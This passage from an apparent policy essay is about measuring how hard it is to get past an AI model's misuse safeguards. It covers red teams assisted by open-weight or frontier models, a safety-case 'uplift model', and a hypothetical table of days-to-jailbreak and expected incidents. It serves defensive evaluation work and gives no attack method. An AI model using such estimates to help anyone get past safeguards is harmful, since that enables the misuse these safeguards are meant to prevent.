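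The open-weight lag gives a rough estimate of how long a test result stays valid. If the red team used the best closed model, the test should cover attackers with open-weight models for about three to seven months, if all else is equal. If it used the best open-weight model, the test covers them only until a better one is released. Kimi K3's weights were due at the end of July 2026 and K3.1 Pro's came out in early November, so a result based on K3 would have stayed valid for about three months. An evaluator who can run only one assisted test will therefore get a longer-lasting result from a closed model, as long as the model's refusals don't hinder the red team.

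Repeating the full test after every model release would be expensive. A developer could first rerun a small sample with the new model and repeat the full test only if the success rate rose by more than an amount fixed in advance. The sample has to be large enough to detect the change. If the true success rate rose from 1% to 5%, a sample of 20 requests would still have about a 36% chance of containing no successes.

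Testing at several levels of attacker capability costs more than a single test, and a developer could still quote only the most flattering result. To choose which result should decide whether to release the model, the developer also needs to estimate how many attackers there are at each level and how much harm they could do.

### How the attacker enters a deployment decision

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one that the AI Security Institute helped to write, a red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so evaluators can test them separately and combine the results.

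The developer then puts the estimated effort into an "uplift model", which calculates how far the safeguards would discourage real misuse. Its other inputs are evidence about what the AI system could help someone do and about who might try. It outputs an estimate of risk, which the developer compares with a limit set beforehand.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. Suppose 1,000 people a year start trying to misuse a model, and the share still trying after $t$ days is $e^{-t/5}$, so most give up within a week. One in 10,000 of those who get past the safeguard causes a serious incident. The developer's limit is 0.01 expected incidents a year, or one per century.

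| Red team's assistance | Days needed to get past the safeguard | People who get past it each year | Expected incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2.5 | 0.00025 |
| Open-weight model | 10 | 135 | 0.014 |
| Frontier model | 3 | 549 | 0.055 |

The estimated risk is one-fortieth of the limit when the red team works unassisted, so the developer would release the model. The same safeguard fails when the red team has either kind of assistance.

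Of course, not everyone would have the help. If a fraction $f$ of these people had a frontier model and the rest had nothing, the risk would reach the limit when

$$0.055f + 0.00025(1-f) = 0.01,$$

which gives $f \approx 18\%$. If a fifth of the attackers had a frontier model, the most likely attacker would still be unassisted, but the release would exceed the developer's limit. A test against the most likely attacker alone would have led to the wrong decision.

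Better open-weight models can also lower the estimated benefit to an attacker of getting past the target's safeguards. Someone who already has a model as good as the target gains little from this, so fewer of the resulting incidents would be due to the target. A developer who updates only the number of days would overstate the risk its own model adds, while updating only the benefit to the attacker would understate it.

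The Institute's design also includes continuous monitoring of risk after release, through repeated evaluations or a bounty programme that pays people for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk rises above the limit, the developer can improve the safeguards or change how it offers the model. In the invented example, a new open-weight model that cut the time needed from 30 days to 10 would push the estimate over the limit even if the safeguard had not changed. The bounty programme might reveal this only after participants had started using the new model, so retesting on the day of its release would give the developer an earlier warning.
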